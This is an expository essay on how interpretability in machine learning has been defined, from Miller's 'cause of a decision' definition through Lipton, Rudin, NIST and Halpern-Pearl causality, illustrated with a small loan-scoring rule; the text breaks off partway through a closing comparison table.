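# Interpretability in machine learning as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision

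## The definition and where it comes from

Interpretability in machine learning is the extent to which people can understand what a system does and why. Researchers have defined it in many ways, and the most quoted definition is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Most readers know this definition from Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an online textbook that researchers have cited thousands of times. Molnar took it from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller credited Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). The wording changed along the way, sometimes in ways that affect the meaning.

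### Models, training and decisions

Machine learning starts from examples. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans. Each record lists some facts about the borrower, which the field calls features, and whether the borrower paid the money back, which is the target. A learning algorithm searches through a set of possible functions for one that turns the features into good guesses about the target. The function it ends up with is the model. (Some writers also use "model" for the algorithm, or for the whole family of functions it searched. The finished function is the thing that accepts or refuses people, so that is the useful sense here.)

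The algorithm ranks candidate functions by their training loss, which measures how badly each one does on the examples. The simplest loss is the share of examples that a function gets wrong. If one function misjudges 130 of the 1,000 loans, its loss is 0.13, and the algorithm prefers it to another that misjudges 150. Many algorithms use smoother losses that also count how confident each wrong guess was, but they still prefer the function with the lower loss. These losses don't measure whether a loan officer could follow the function. A function that fits on an index card and one that needs a million coefficients could both have a loss of 0.13, and they would then rank equally.

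A decision is any single output of the model. Miller deliberately uses the word broadly to cover both categorizations and choices of action, so labeling a photograph of a spider and refusing a loan are both decisions.

Now suppose that training gave the lender this rule, invented and small enough to check by hand:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Has missed a payment | 2 |
| Has debts above 40% of income | 1 |
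| Has held the current job for under a year | 1 |

The lender adds up the points and refuses the loan at 2 or more. An applicant with debts at 45% of income and seven months in the job scores 2 and doesn't get the loan. With two years in the job, the same applicant would score 1 and get it. Three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant, and the lender refuses five of them: the four with a missed payment, and the one with heavy debts and a new job but no missed payment.

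### Why people want the cause

A low loss on its own can be misleading. In the *Introduction* to the 2025 edition of his textbook, Molnar retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's posture and face. Machine learning models have also relied on irrelevant cues. One classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the pictures, and another detected whales from artifacts in the audio files rather than the whales' sounds. Neither flaw lowered the test scores, because the test data had the same snow and artifacts.

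*Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter Molnar added in the same edition, gives a more serious example from medicine. A model predicted that emergency room patients with pneumonia were less likely to die of it if they also had asthma, even though asthma is a known risk factor. The pattern arose because doctors gave asthma patients antibiotics earlier and more aggressively, and no feature recorded the treatment. The prediction was accurate for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed care least could have done great harm. The researchers caught the problem only because they could read the model.

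People affected by a decision also have reasons to want to understand it. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal, or to do better next time, has to know what the refusal was based on. In the loan example, "pay down your debts" is good advice for the applicant with heavy debts and a new job, but useless to one who has missed a payment, since the missed payment alone brings the score to 2. More generally, according to psychologists whose work Miller reports, people mostly ask for explanations of things they did not expect, and they want a stable picture that lets them predict and control what happens next.

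Sometimes people don't need to know the cause of a decision. *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter from an older edition of Molnar's book, gives the examples of film recommendations, where a mistake does little harm, and optical character recognition, which engineers have studied and tested for so long that its results are reason enough to trust it.

In these cases, "the cause" could mean the cause of the model's output or the cause of the outcome it predicts. A phone company that predicts which customers will leave wants to know why they leave, but the definition covers only why the model predicts that they will. The two causes can differ. For the pneumonia patients, asthma was the reason the model predicted a low risk, but it was not what kept them alive.

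### How the sentence got its wording

In a survey presented at a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, Biran and Cotton considered systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", according to *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023). Adadi and Berrada used nearly the same phrase a year later, in a passage reprinted in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026).

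Miller says that he uses Biran and Cotton's definition, which he gives as the "degree to which an observer can understand" a decision's cause. This differs from the phrase Rogha quotes more than Miller's credit suggests. "Operations" covers everything a system does, while "the cause of a decision" is only what brought about one output. A person can understand why one loan was refused with only a vague idea of the overall rule. Biran and Cotton's "if" also divides systems into those people can understand and those they cannot, whereas "degree" places them on a scale. Rogha writes that Miller adapted the definition, which seems the fairer description. Miller kept Biran and Cotton's idea that a human has to understand the system and, as far as the quotations show, added the cause and the degree himself.

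The word "human" then returned in Molnar's chapter *Interpretability*, which cites Miller's 2017 preprint. The August 2018 revision of the preprint uses "an observer", as does the 2019 journal version as quoted by Zschech and colleagues. The substitution was probably Molnar's own, and it is consistent with Miller, whose introduction also refers to how well "a human" could understand a decision. It does shift the emphasis slightly. "An observer" is a particular person considering a particular decision, whereas "a human" is easily read as "people in general", as if a model had one level of interpretability for everybody. The reworded sentence now circulates under Miller's name, and O'Reilly's *Model Explainability and Interpretability*, a chapter in a later textbook, credits him with a version about "human beings".

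Molnar has only ever offered the definition as a convenience. An earlier version of *Interpretability* opens by stating that no mathematical definition exists, then introduces Miller's as a non-mathematical one that Molnar likes. A later version softens the opening to say that interpretability is "difficult to (mathematically) define". The 2025 edition, as Zschech and colleagues quote it, keeps the wording of Miller's definition unchanged from the earlier version.

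### A rival definition: predicting the result

Right after Miller's definition, Molnar gives a second one, "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Molnar reworded this one too, from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), where Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results".

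The researchers wanted a definition they could test. Their method, MMD-critic, searches a large dataset for a few typical examples, called prototypes, and a few that the prototypes fail to represent, called criticisms. For pictures of one breed of dog, the criticisms included dogs in costumes. In a pilot study, people had to assign a new picture to one of several groups. They saw either all the pictures in each group, only prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, or a small set of pictures. Under the definition, the researchers could compare these conditions by how accurately and quickly people answered.

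Molnar's "consistently" loses some of this, because a person who makes the same wrong prediction every time is consistent. It also leaves out speed, although a rule that takes an afternoon to work through with pencil and paper is surely less interpretable than one that takes ten seconds.

The larger difference from Miller's definition is that Kim and colleagues do not mention causes. Suppose all the lender's applicants with 2 points or more happen to live in one part of town. A clerk who has noticed this can predict every decision from the address but is wrong about the cause, because the rule does not use addresses. Conversely, an applicant who learns that a missed payment led to the rejection knows the cause of that decision, but may not be able to predict the decision for a neighbor who has always paid on time but has heavy debts and a new job.

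The force of the clerk's example depends on what counts as a prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a later paper that builds on the predictive idea, treats people as understanding a model's rules if they can use the rules they infer to predict its output correctly, including on data they have not seen. The clerk, who looks at applicants' records when the model looks at where they live, meets that standard only until someone with a spotless record applies from an area the model rejects. Correct prediction across enough varied cases is therefore decent evidence that a person has found the cause, but not proof, because a clerk who never meets such an applicant will keep predicting correctly for the wrong reason.

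Some recent work merges the two ideas. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) jointly credits Kim and colleagues and Miller with the view that a user should be able to predict both a method's results and their cause. Neither source says quite that. The combined requirement is stricter than either original, and neither the clerk nor the applicant would meet it.

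### Interpretability, explanation and justification

Miller distinguishes interpretability from explanation, which he defines as an answer to a why-question. A good explanation, according to the evidence he surveys, gives only one or two causes and contrasts the outcome with the one the person expected. Explaining a decision is one way to help an observer understand it. He also mentions introspection and making decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. For example, if a lender publishes the points table it uses to score loan applications, rejected applicants can add up their points and see why they were turned down without the lender explaining it to them.

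He also separates explanation from justification, again following Biran and Cotton. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how it was made. Suppose a lender could send either of two refusal letters. In the first, the lender writes that the applicant missed a payment, which scores 2 points, and that it refuses applicants at 2 points. In the second, it writes that a third of its past borrowers with similar records failed to repay. The second letter may be true and persuasive, but the lender could send it unchanged whether the refusal came from the points table, a neural network or a loan officer, so the applicant cannot learn from it how the decision was made.

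Another of Biran's papers from that year, *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), written with McKeown, shows why someone might still want justifications. It starts from the problem that a prediction is of limited use to people who cannot justify their trust in it. That need is real, but it differs from the need to understand a decision's cause. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation might sometimes work better than the true cause. The person would then trust the decision more without understanding its cause any better, so by Miller's definition interpretability would not have increased.

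Not all papers follow these distinctions. For example, *Goals of Interpretability* describes a rejected applicant who needs a "justification for why that prediction was made", which is an explanation in Miller's terms.

Miller equates "explainability" with interpretability, and the older editions of Molnar's *Interpretability* follow him in using the two words interchangeably. By 2025 Molnar had changed his mind and described explainability as "a stronger term requiring interpretability and additional context", in a passage that Zschech and colleagues quote.

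The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes much more sharply between interpretable and "explainable" machine learning. In her 2019 definitions, which Zschech and colleagues reprint, an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. Explainable machine learning leaves a black box in place and builds a second model afterwards to explain it. Her example of such an explanation, which could come from the lender, is that the black box rates people who are behind on their current credit as more likely to default on a new loan.

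The second model matches the first in most cases, but not all. Suppose the lender hid the points table and gave a simpler explanation, that it refuses people who have missed a payment. This rule correctly predicts the decision for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. The eighth kind has heavy debts, a new job and no missed payments. The rule predicts that these applicants will get a loan, but the lender refuses them, so the rule cannot explain the decision to the people with the most reason to ask about it.

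A simple formula can also be a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, counts a formula as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. If the lender kept the loan rule secret, it would be a black box to every applicant, even though it is simple enough for a twelve-year-old to apply.

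Miller's definition is compatible with both sides of this dispute, because an observer could understand the cause of a decision through either a simple model or a good explanation of a complicated one. An explanation that gets the cause wrong would not meet the definition, and such explanations are a large part of Rudin's worry.

### Understanding as a criterion in the computation

Miller's paper opens by describing two complementary ways to make intelligent systems more transparent. One is to explain decisions to people explicitly. The other is to make "how well a human could understand the decisions in the given context" one of the criteria used in computing those decisions. He says this second approach is often called interpretability or explainability.

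On this reading, a designer can ask for interpretability in advance. *Methods Overview*, from Molnar's 2025 edition, similarly distinguishes interpretability by design, where one trains a model that people can read, from post-hoc interpretability, where one applies a method to a model after training. Miller's remark is about how a system computes its decisions, not about training in particular, but it can easily be extended to training. If human understanding can be one criterion among several, a designer can add a penalty to the training loss for functions that are hard to follow. The penalty would favor a model short enough to fit on an index card over one with a million coefficients.

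To do that, somebody has to turn the criterion into a number or a condition that a computer can check, but the definition's key words are all vague. For the applicant with heavy debts and a new job, the "cause" might be the debts, the job, the two together, the 2-point threshold, or the past loans from which the algorithm worked out the points. "A human" might be the applicant, the loan officer or an auditor. Berente and colleagues, whose definition Zschech and colleagues also collect, accept that an algorithm can be interpretable for one person and not for another. "Understand" might mean being able to recite the rule, predict the next decision, or say what would have changed the last one. "Degree" implies a scale, but Molnar only orders models, calling one more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier for a human to comprehend. This ordering puts the points table ahead of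 the million coefficients, but it doesn't settle whether a table with four questions is less interpretable than one with three, or by how much.

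## Why no formal definition has been agreed

Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions of interpretability, but none has won general acceptance. Fairness and privacy are vague words too, but computer scientists have formally defined both, and research on them has flourished since. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted the same for interpretability. Researchers disagree about why no definition has been accepted. Some think the word covers too many properties. Others think that interpretability depends on the audience, or that nobody has a settled account of understanding. A few doubt that the field needs a definition at all.

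### One word for several properties

Authors often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) suggested that either everybody agreed on the meaning and nobody had bothered to write it down, or there was no agreed meaning. After reading the literature, he concluded that there was none. He found the term used for four different properties. Three are kinds of transparency, which concern how a model works, and the fourth is post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from a model after training.

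The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability. A model has it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The lender's points table passes easily, since anyone can add three small numbers. Lipton notes that this property has two versions, because a large model may need only a few steps to produce a single output. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases by asking one yes-or-no question after another, can have 4,096 endpoints if it asks each applicant 12 questions. An applicant could check her own refusal in a minute, though nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Miller's definition concerns the cause of one decision, so how easily she can check her refusal matters more to it than the size of the tree.

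Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as "one point for debts above 40% of income" does. If the lender replaced its three questions with three unnamed scores from a data broker, a clerk could still add them up but could not tell an applicant what they measured. Even parts that look readable can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

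Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm, not the finished model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution. For deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple units, Lipton says that nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. A proof about training may reassure an engineer who retrains the model every month, but it doesn't help an applicant find out why the lender refused her.

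Post-hoc explanations include a written reason, a picture of the parts of an image that most affected the output, and a list of similar past cases. Lipton points out that people can offer only this kind of explanation for their own decisions. A loan officer can't show anyone the workings of his brain, and the reasons he gives may not describe how he made the decision. So someone who accepts his reasons but rejects a neural network because its workings are hidden is applying two standards.

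Lipton used these four properties to challenge the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, whereas networks can use nearly raw data that people recognize. In earlier research on clinical records, Lipton and his coauthors found that linear models could approach a network's performance only by losing decomposability.

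The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts most of this but thinks it counts less against linear models than it seems to. He argues that extra inputs make every kind of model harder to grasp, not just linear ones. Weights can also change sign when someone adds an input, but he regards this as a problem for people who want to learn about the world from the model. A person can understand what a model does with vaccination and still learn nothing reliable about flu. Miller's definition likewise concerns only the model's decision.

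Lipton's breakdown shows that no single definition can match everything people call interpretability, though the separate properties may still be definable. Simulatability is already close to measurable, and the main gap is the word "reasonable". Lipton plays this down because human capacities are limited, so the ambiguity "might span only several orders of magnitude", but even three orders of magnitude is the difference between ten seconds and almost three hours.

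### Standing in for goals that nobody can write down

Doshi-Velez and Kim started from a dictionary and defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or to present it, "in understandable terms to a human". This definition is hard to formalize because "explain" and "understandable" are as vague as "interpretability", and the two researchers acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They argue that people need interpretability because the problem statement is incomplete, meaning that something people care about is missing from the objective the model was built to meet.

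Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. But if a clinic's system optimizes cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment, error bars on the cholesterol figures won't reveal the omission. The lender's training loss is incomplete in the same way, because it counts only wrong guesses. Suppose the question about job tenure mostly picks out people who have just returned to work after caring for a child. The objective doesn't address this, but a loan officer who reads the table might notice it.

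If the lender could state all of its goals precisely, it could put them into the objective and would have much less reason to read the model. Lipton makes nearly the same point. Interpretability could still have a formal definition even though it stands in for goals that don't, because a tool can be well defined when its uses are open-ended. For example, an auditor's right to see every invoice is easy to define, although nobody can list the frauds it will reveal.

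If the goals of interpretability are open-ended, nobody can conclusively check a proposed definition against them. A measure that rewards models in which people can spot an unfair question may be poor at identifying models in which they can spot faulty data. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that the right kind of explanation depends on what is missing from the problem statement, whether the user cares about one decision or the general pattern, and how much time and knowledge the user has. A doctor at a bedside needs to understand quickly, whereas a scientist may have days. They also suggest that seemingly unrelated tasks could have similar needs. For example, preventing medical errors at the bedside and catching abusive posts on social media both require someone to judge a single case quickly.

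Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to settle questions about interpretability with data. They imagined a large grid with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and in each cell a score for how well people did the task with that method's help. Statistical analysis of the grid could then reveal which underlying factors matter. They admitted that filling the grid would be expensive, since every cell needs its own study with real users, so they also proposed cheaper levels of testing, the cheapest of which uses proxies and involves no people.

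### Interpretable to whom

At a workshop in 2018, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying for whom. They distinguished six roles that a person can have in relation to a machine learning system, and one of their examples is a loan application:

| Role | Who it is at a lender | What that person wants |
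|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | To improve the system |
| Operator | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how to act on the output | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To know why, and perhaps to challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records went into training | To know how the lender uses their data |
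| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | To check the system and its past decisions |

One person can have several roles, and it isn't always obvious who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor, who is accountable for the advice, or the patient, who has the final say.

These people's interests can also conflict. The applicant wants to know what would lower her risk score, while the lender may worry that she will use the knowledge to game the system. Lipton describes how borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio without any change in their income or habits. A lender could therefore reasonably want a model that the regulator understands in full and the applicant only in part, and a single number for the model's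 interpretability could not capture that difference.

This argument rules out only definitions that don't specify an audience. A sign's legibility depends on the reader's eyesight, yet highway engineers set standards for it by specifying a distance and a typical driver. A lender could similarly require that nine out of ten applicants be able to name the facts behind their refusal after looking at the table for a minute. Tomsett and colleagues themselves think interpretability should be measurable, and they consider their definition compatible with an early mathematical framework. Describing the audience well enough is harder. Specifying a role isn't sufficient, because an accountant and someone who struggles with percentages could both be applicants.

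In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) warns that explanations become trivial if the person who asks for one is free to decide what counts as an adequate answer. A rejected loan applicant might be satisfied with an astrological explanation, for example, but she would not know why the lender refused her. Räz thinks a good explanation must be both understandable and factual, and that these requirements are in tension. A complete history of how a model arrived at an output, including all the training data, would be factual but too long for anyone to take in. Simplifying it makes it easier to understand but leaves out or distorts some of the facts.

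### Interpretability as a matter of form

Some physicists instead define interpretability without reference to an audience. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns the structure of a model and is "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". They give the example of Newton's law of gravity, which would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because people can see from the form of the equation how the force depends on mass and distance. They compare interpretability to description length, roughly how short a full description of the model can be. They use "explainability" for the further step of connecting the model to what scientists already know about the subject.

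Defining interpretability by a model's form would suit anyone who wants a formal definition, because a computer can inspect the form without human volunteers, and the result would be the same for everyone. This definition also fits part of the ordinary idea of interpretability, since a points table is simpler than a million coefficients regardless of who reads it.

But people don't respond to form alone. Suppose the lender changes the points from 2, 1 and 1 to 2.37, 1.19 and 1.18 and moves the cutoff from 2 to 2.37. Every applicant gets the same decision, because 1.19 and 1.18 add up to 2.37. The form is also the same, so the two tables should be equally interpretable if only form matters. Yet a clerk would make more mistakes with the second table, and an applicant would wonder what the decimals meant. Gambhir and colleagues make one exception for values, which is that setting a parameter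 to zero can simplify a model. If the job question scored 0 points, for example, the lender could drop it. The decimals show that other values can matter too, at least to someone adding up the points in their head.

The physicists don't consistently define interpretability by a model's form either. They rank proprietary models as the least interpretable because nobody can interpret a model they have no access to. But access isn't part of a model's form, and the lender's table would have the same structure if the lender kept it secret. They also call the definition subjective, because "the model designer or user decides what they can interpret". The most sensible reading is probably that form determines how much there is to understand, while people differ in how much of it they can understand. Even then, somebody has to decide which features of the form count, and they can justify that choice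 only by finding out what people have trouble understanding.

### What it takes to understand a model

A definition that specifies who must understand a decision still has to specify what counts as understanding it. Philosophers have argued about understanding for decades, and *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) draws on that debate to distinguish understanding from explanation.

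Erasmus and colleagues argue that even the most complicated neural network already has an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network, used at a hospital, that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain why it put an image in a particular category, a researcher could list the numbers that encode the image, every weight in the network, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category. The result follows deductively from this list, so the list counts as what philosophers call a deductive-nomological explanation, which derives an event from a general law and particular facts. No radiologist could follow the list, but Erasmus and colleagues say its length doesn't stop it from being an explanation. As models grow, people lose understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation.

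On this view, interpreting an explanation means deriving another from it that is easier to understand. A researcher might restrict the explanation to a single patient, replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs, or replace an unexplained variable with "radiologically white tissue". A model is interpretable if someone can interpret it in this way.

The account explains why people can find a network baffling even when they can inspect all its weights. But under it, an explanation can leave people wrong about the cause of a decision, which Miller's definition requires them to understand. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a standard philosophical example, in which one deduces that some salt will dissolve from the facts that it has been hexed and that hexed salt dissolves, although the hex does nothing. They reply that an irrelevant premise makes an explanation worse,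 but it is still an explanation. Suppose, though, that a lender rejects everyone who has missed a payment, including an applicant born on a Tuesday. Her rejection follows validly from the true premise that the lender rejects everyone who was born on a Tuesday and has missed a payment. If she concluded from this that her day of birth had counted against her, she would be wrong about the cause. Räz adds that fitting the deductive model is weak evidence that an explanation is good, since some poor ones fit it too.

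The account also leaves "more understandable" undefined. Erasmus and colleagues report that philosophers generally agree that understanding requires more than an explanation, but not on what else it requires. One proposal is that a person understands a theory if she can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Another requires a particular psychological state, called grasping, and a third requires a mental state that resembles scientific knowledge. For the loan rule, the first would mean seeing, without calculating, that a missed payment always leads to refusal. That would be fairly easy to test, but it is much less clear how to test for grasping.

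In *ML interpretability*, Räz looks at models that most people already consider interpretable and asks what makes them so. He considers only the function from inputs to outputs, leaving aside how training produced it and whether it represents the world accurately. Even within this narrow scope, he finds that people understand linear models and decision trees in quite different ways.

In a linear model, an input has the same effect in every case, so someone who learns that heavy debts add 1 to one applicant's score knows that they add 1 to everyone's. People understand a decision tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the cases, and they can't infer what happens in one branch from another. Räz looked for a shared mathematical property that could explain why both families are easy to understand. Small trees needn't be linear or continuous, and their outputs can both rise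 and fall as an input increases. The only functions in both families give the same output for every input.

The loan rule shows how much depends on the way someone writes a function down. As a sum, the lender's score takes one line. As a tree, it needs eight endpoints, one for each kind of applicant, because each fact changes the score whatever the other facts are. The yes-or-no decision, however, makes a tree with only four endpoints:

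- If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
- If not, and debts are at or below 40% of income, lend.
- If debts are higher and the job is less than a year old, refuse.
- If debts are higher and the job is older, lend.

The table and this small tree make identical decisions for all eight kinds of applicant. A rejected applicant can find her reasons faster in the tree, while the table shows how the lender weighs each fact against the others. The two therefore don't seem equally interpretable for every purpose, as they would be if interpretability depended only on the function they compute.

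Räz concludes that interpretability varies along at least four dimensions. It falls as a model takes more inputs, as the model gets bigger, as the effect of a single input becomes less linear, and as inputs interact in more complicated ways. Researchers can measure each of these, but they have no agreed way to combine them. For instance, generalized additive models allow almost any smooth curve for each input but normally rule out interactions, while MARS allows some interactions but builds them from straight-line pieces. Which is easier to understand depends on how much harder a wiggly curve is to understand than an interaction, and Räz finds no principled way to weigh the two. MARS penalizes both extra variables and extra splits, so its designers had to choose a weighting anyway, and Räz describes their choice as pragmatic.

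The lack of a scale seems to be the most serious obstacle discussed so far. A definition can specify its audience and use one of Lipton's properties, but there is no common unit for measuring the different ways a model can be simple.

### Official definitions

An official body could end some of the confusion by choosing a meaning and requiring others to use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to choose one in a report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), but the report is not a standard, so nobody has to adopt its terms.

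Drawing on experimental psychology, Broniatowski treats interpretation and explanation as two different mental processes. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation is what the output means for the person, given her goals and the system's purpose. The interpretation should contain only as much detail as she needs to decide what to do. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For the applicant with heavy debts and a new job, the explanation is that 1 and 1 make 2, the lender's cutoff, and the interpretation might be that she should pay down her debts before she applies again.

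Broniatowski's terms in the NIST report are hard to reconcile with Miller's. In Broniatowski's sense, a driver who sees a warning light and takes her car to the mechanic has interpreted the light correctly, even if she has no idea what set it off. Miller uses "interpretability" to mean an understanding of the cause, which is closer to what Broniatowski calls explanation. Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, use the two terms in almost the opposite way to Broniatowski. For them, interpretability concerns the mechanism, and explainability connects it to what people know about the subject. A supplier who promised an "interpretable" credit model could meet Broniatowski's definition but not the physicists', or the reverse.

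Laws tend to require reasons or explanations instead. Broniatowski quotes the rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which require a lender to disclose its main reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement is close to Miller's definition because it concerns the facts that produced a particular decision, but it doesn't specify whether the applicant has to understand them. A letter listing forty factors in technical language could accurately reflect the lender's model without helping the applicant understand the decision. Broniatowski also quotes a passage from the European Union's data protection regulation that mentions a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but the quoted words don't specify what an explanation has to contain.

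### Whether the field needs a definition

The philosopher Krishnan thinks the search for a definition is a mistake. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she argues that the search encourages people to treat every problem with opaque models as a call for more transparency, when other solutions may exist. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination can compare how often the lender refuses different groups of applicants. The regulator needs the decisions and the group memberships for this, but not the points table.

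Benjamin Leblanc points out in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) that reading a model isn't enough to show that it is fair. Seemingly neutral facts can reveal race or sex when combined in ways no reader would spot, so researchers mostly use statistics to demonstrate fairness. Trust may not require interpretability either. Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, people should be able to trust a sufficiently accurate model without interpreting it.

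But a statistical test can only find the problem it was designed to look for, and researchers found the asthma effect in the pneumonia model because they could read the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness argument is about such cases. Comparing refusal rates also doesn't explain why a lender turned down a particular applicant. Krishnan's argument therefore reduces the number of problems that call for interpretability, but some remain. Erasmus and colleagues similarly reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to give up on defining the term.

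Räz argues that a notion can be varied and still be clear. Mathematicians prove different theorems by very different methods, yet they can usually tell whether a given proof works. Similarly, he thinks one can say clearly what people understand about a linear model or a small decision tree without a single formula that covers both.

Rudin, who prefers simple models to explanations of black boxes, would leave the criteria to each field. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she complains that research on interpretability has drifted away from real problems. In some fields a model should respect physical laws, and in others its parts should add up. In lending, a natural condition is that a worse record should never improve an applicant's chances. The points table meets this condition because no answer takes points away, and a computer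 could check it in a much larger model. The same condition would make little sense for photographs, because a brighter pixel doesn't always make a picture look more like a dog. Rudin's approach therefore permits precise definitions for particular fields, but not a single definition for all of them.

Leblanc draws a more skeptical conclusion from Rudin's work. He defines interpretability as how well a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone, and infers that any judgment of it "is an opinion". This goes too far, because whether people have identified the cause of a decision is a question of fact, even if their preferences among models may be opinions. The clerk who thinks the lender decides by address may sincerely believe he understands the rule, but he is wrong, and testing his rule on one well-chosen applicant would prove it.

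Rudin's approach doesn't easily allow comparison across fields or kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that much of the research relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a type of model interpretable and then look for the most accurate model of that type. This left them unable to say whether all models of the type were equally interpretable, or how a model that uses few features compares with one that uses few examples. Suppose a rival lender keeps the files of four past borrowers and treats each new applicant like the one she most resembles. Comparing the number of questions (three) with the number of files (four) won't settle which system is easier to understand, because judging resemblance is a different task from adding up points.

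The two lenders could run an experiment, giving each applicant one system or the other, but they would first have to agree on what applicants should be able to do. Applicants with the points table might be better at saying what would have changed the decision, while those with the four files might be quicker to guess the outcome for a neighbor. Lipton advises anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to fix a specific definition first. For the lenders, that would mean choosing between those two tests before they saw the results.

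## What counts as the cause of a decision

Asking what would have changed a decision is also the usual way to look for its cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that most recent definitions of causation start from the same idea. He studies actual causality, which concerns particular events, such as one smoker's cancer, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Miller's definition of interpretability also refers to this kind of cause, because it is about a single decision.

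### But-for causes in the loan rule

The applicant with heavy debts and a new job would have got the loan if she had either owed less or been in the job longer, so each fact is a but-for cause of her refusal. The lender's cutoff is also a but-for cause, since she would have got the loan if the lender refused people only at 3 points. The but-for test can find several causes for one decision, and it doesn't rank them.

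The but-for test fails for an applicant who is refused with a score of 4 because she has missed a payment, has heavy debts and has a new job. Removing the missed payment would lower her score to 2, and removing either the heavy debts or the new job would lower it to 3, so no single change would reverse the refusal. The test therefore wrongly implies that none of the three facts caused it.

Some pairs of changes do reverse the decision. If she had neither missed a payment nor run up heavy debts, she would score 1 and get the loan. Changing both the missed payment and the new job would also reverse it. Changing only the debts and the job would not, because the missed payment still adds 2 points.

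Halpern illustrates the same problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet people would still say she broke the bottle.

### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, proposed a definition for such cases. They describe a situation with variables, plus equations that fix how some variables depend on others. For the loan rule, three yes-or-no variables can record the facts about the applicant, and a fourth the decision. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

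- The facts and the outcome both really occurred.
- Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other variables fixed at particular values.
- The set is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

The definition has three versions, which differ only in what the middle condition allows one to do with the other variables. The original, from 2001, allows one to imagine values they didn't actually have. For example, one may imagine that the applicant with all three facts never missed a payment. She then scores 2 with her debts and 1 without them, so the debts determine the outcome and count as a cause. The outcome must also return when one restores the debts but keeps the imagined change. The updated version, from 2005, is stricter because the outcome must also return when one keeps only some of the imagined changes.

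Halpern's modified version, from 2015, allows the other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. X = x can cause an outcome φ only if there are an alternative value x′ and a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, meaning that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false.

The loan rule is just complicated enough to separate all three versions:

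| Applicant | But-for test | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts, new job (2 points) | Debts; job | Debts; job | Debts; job | Debts; job |
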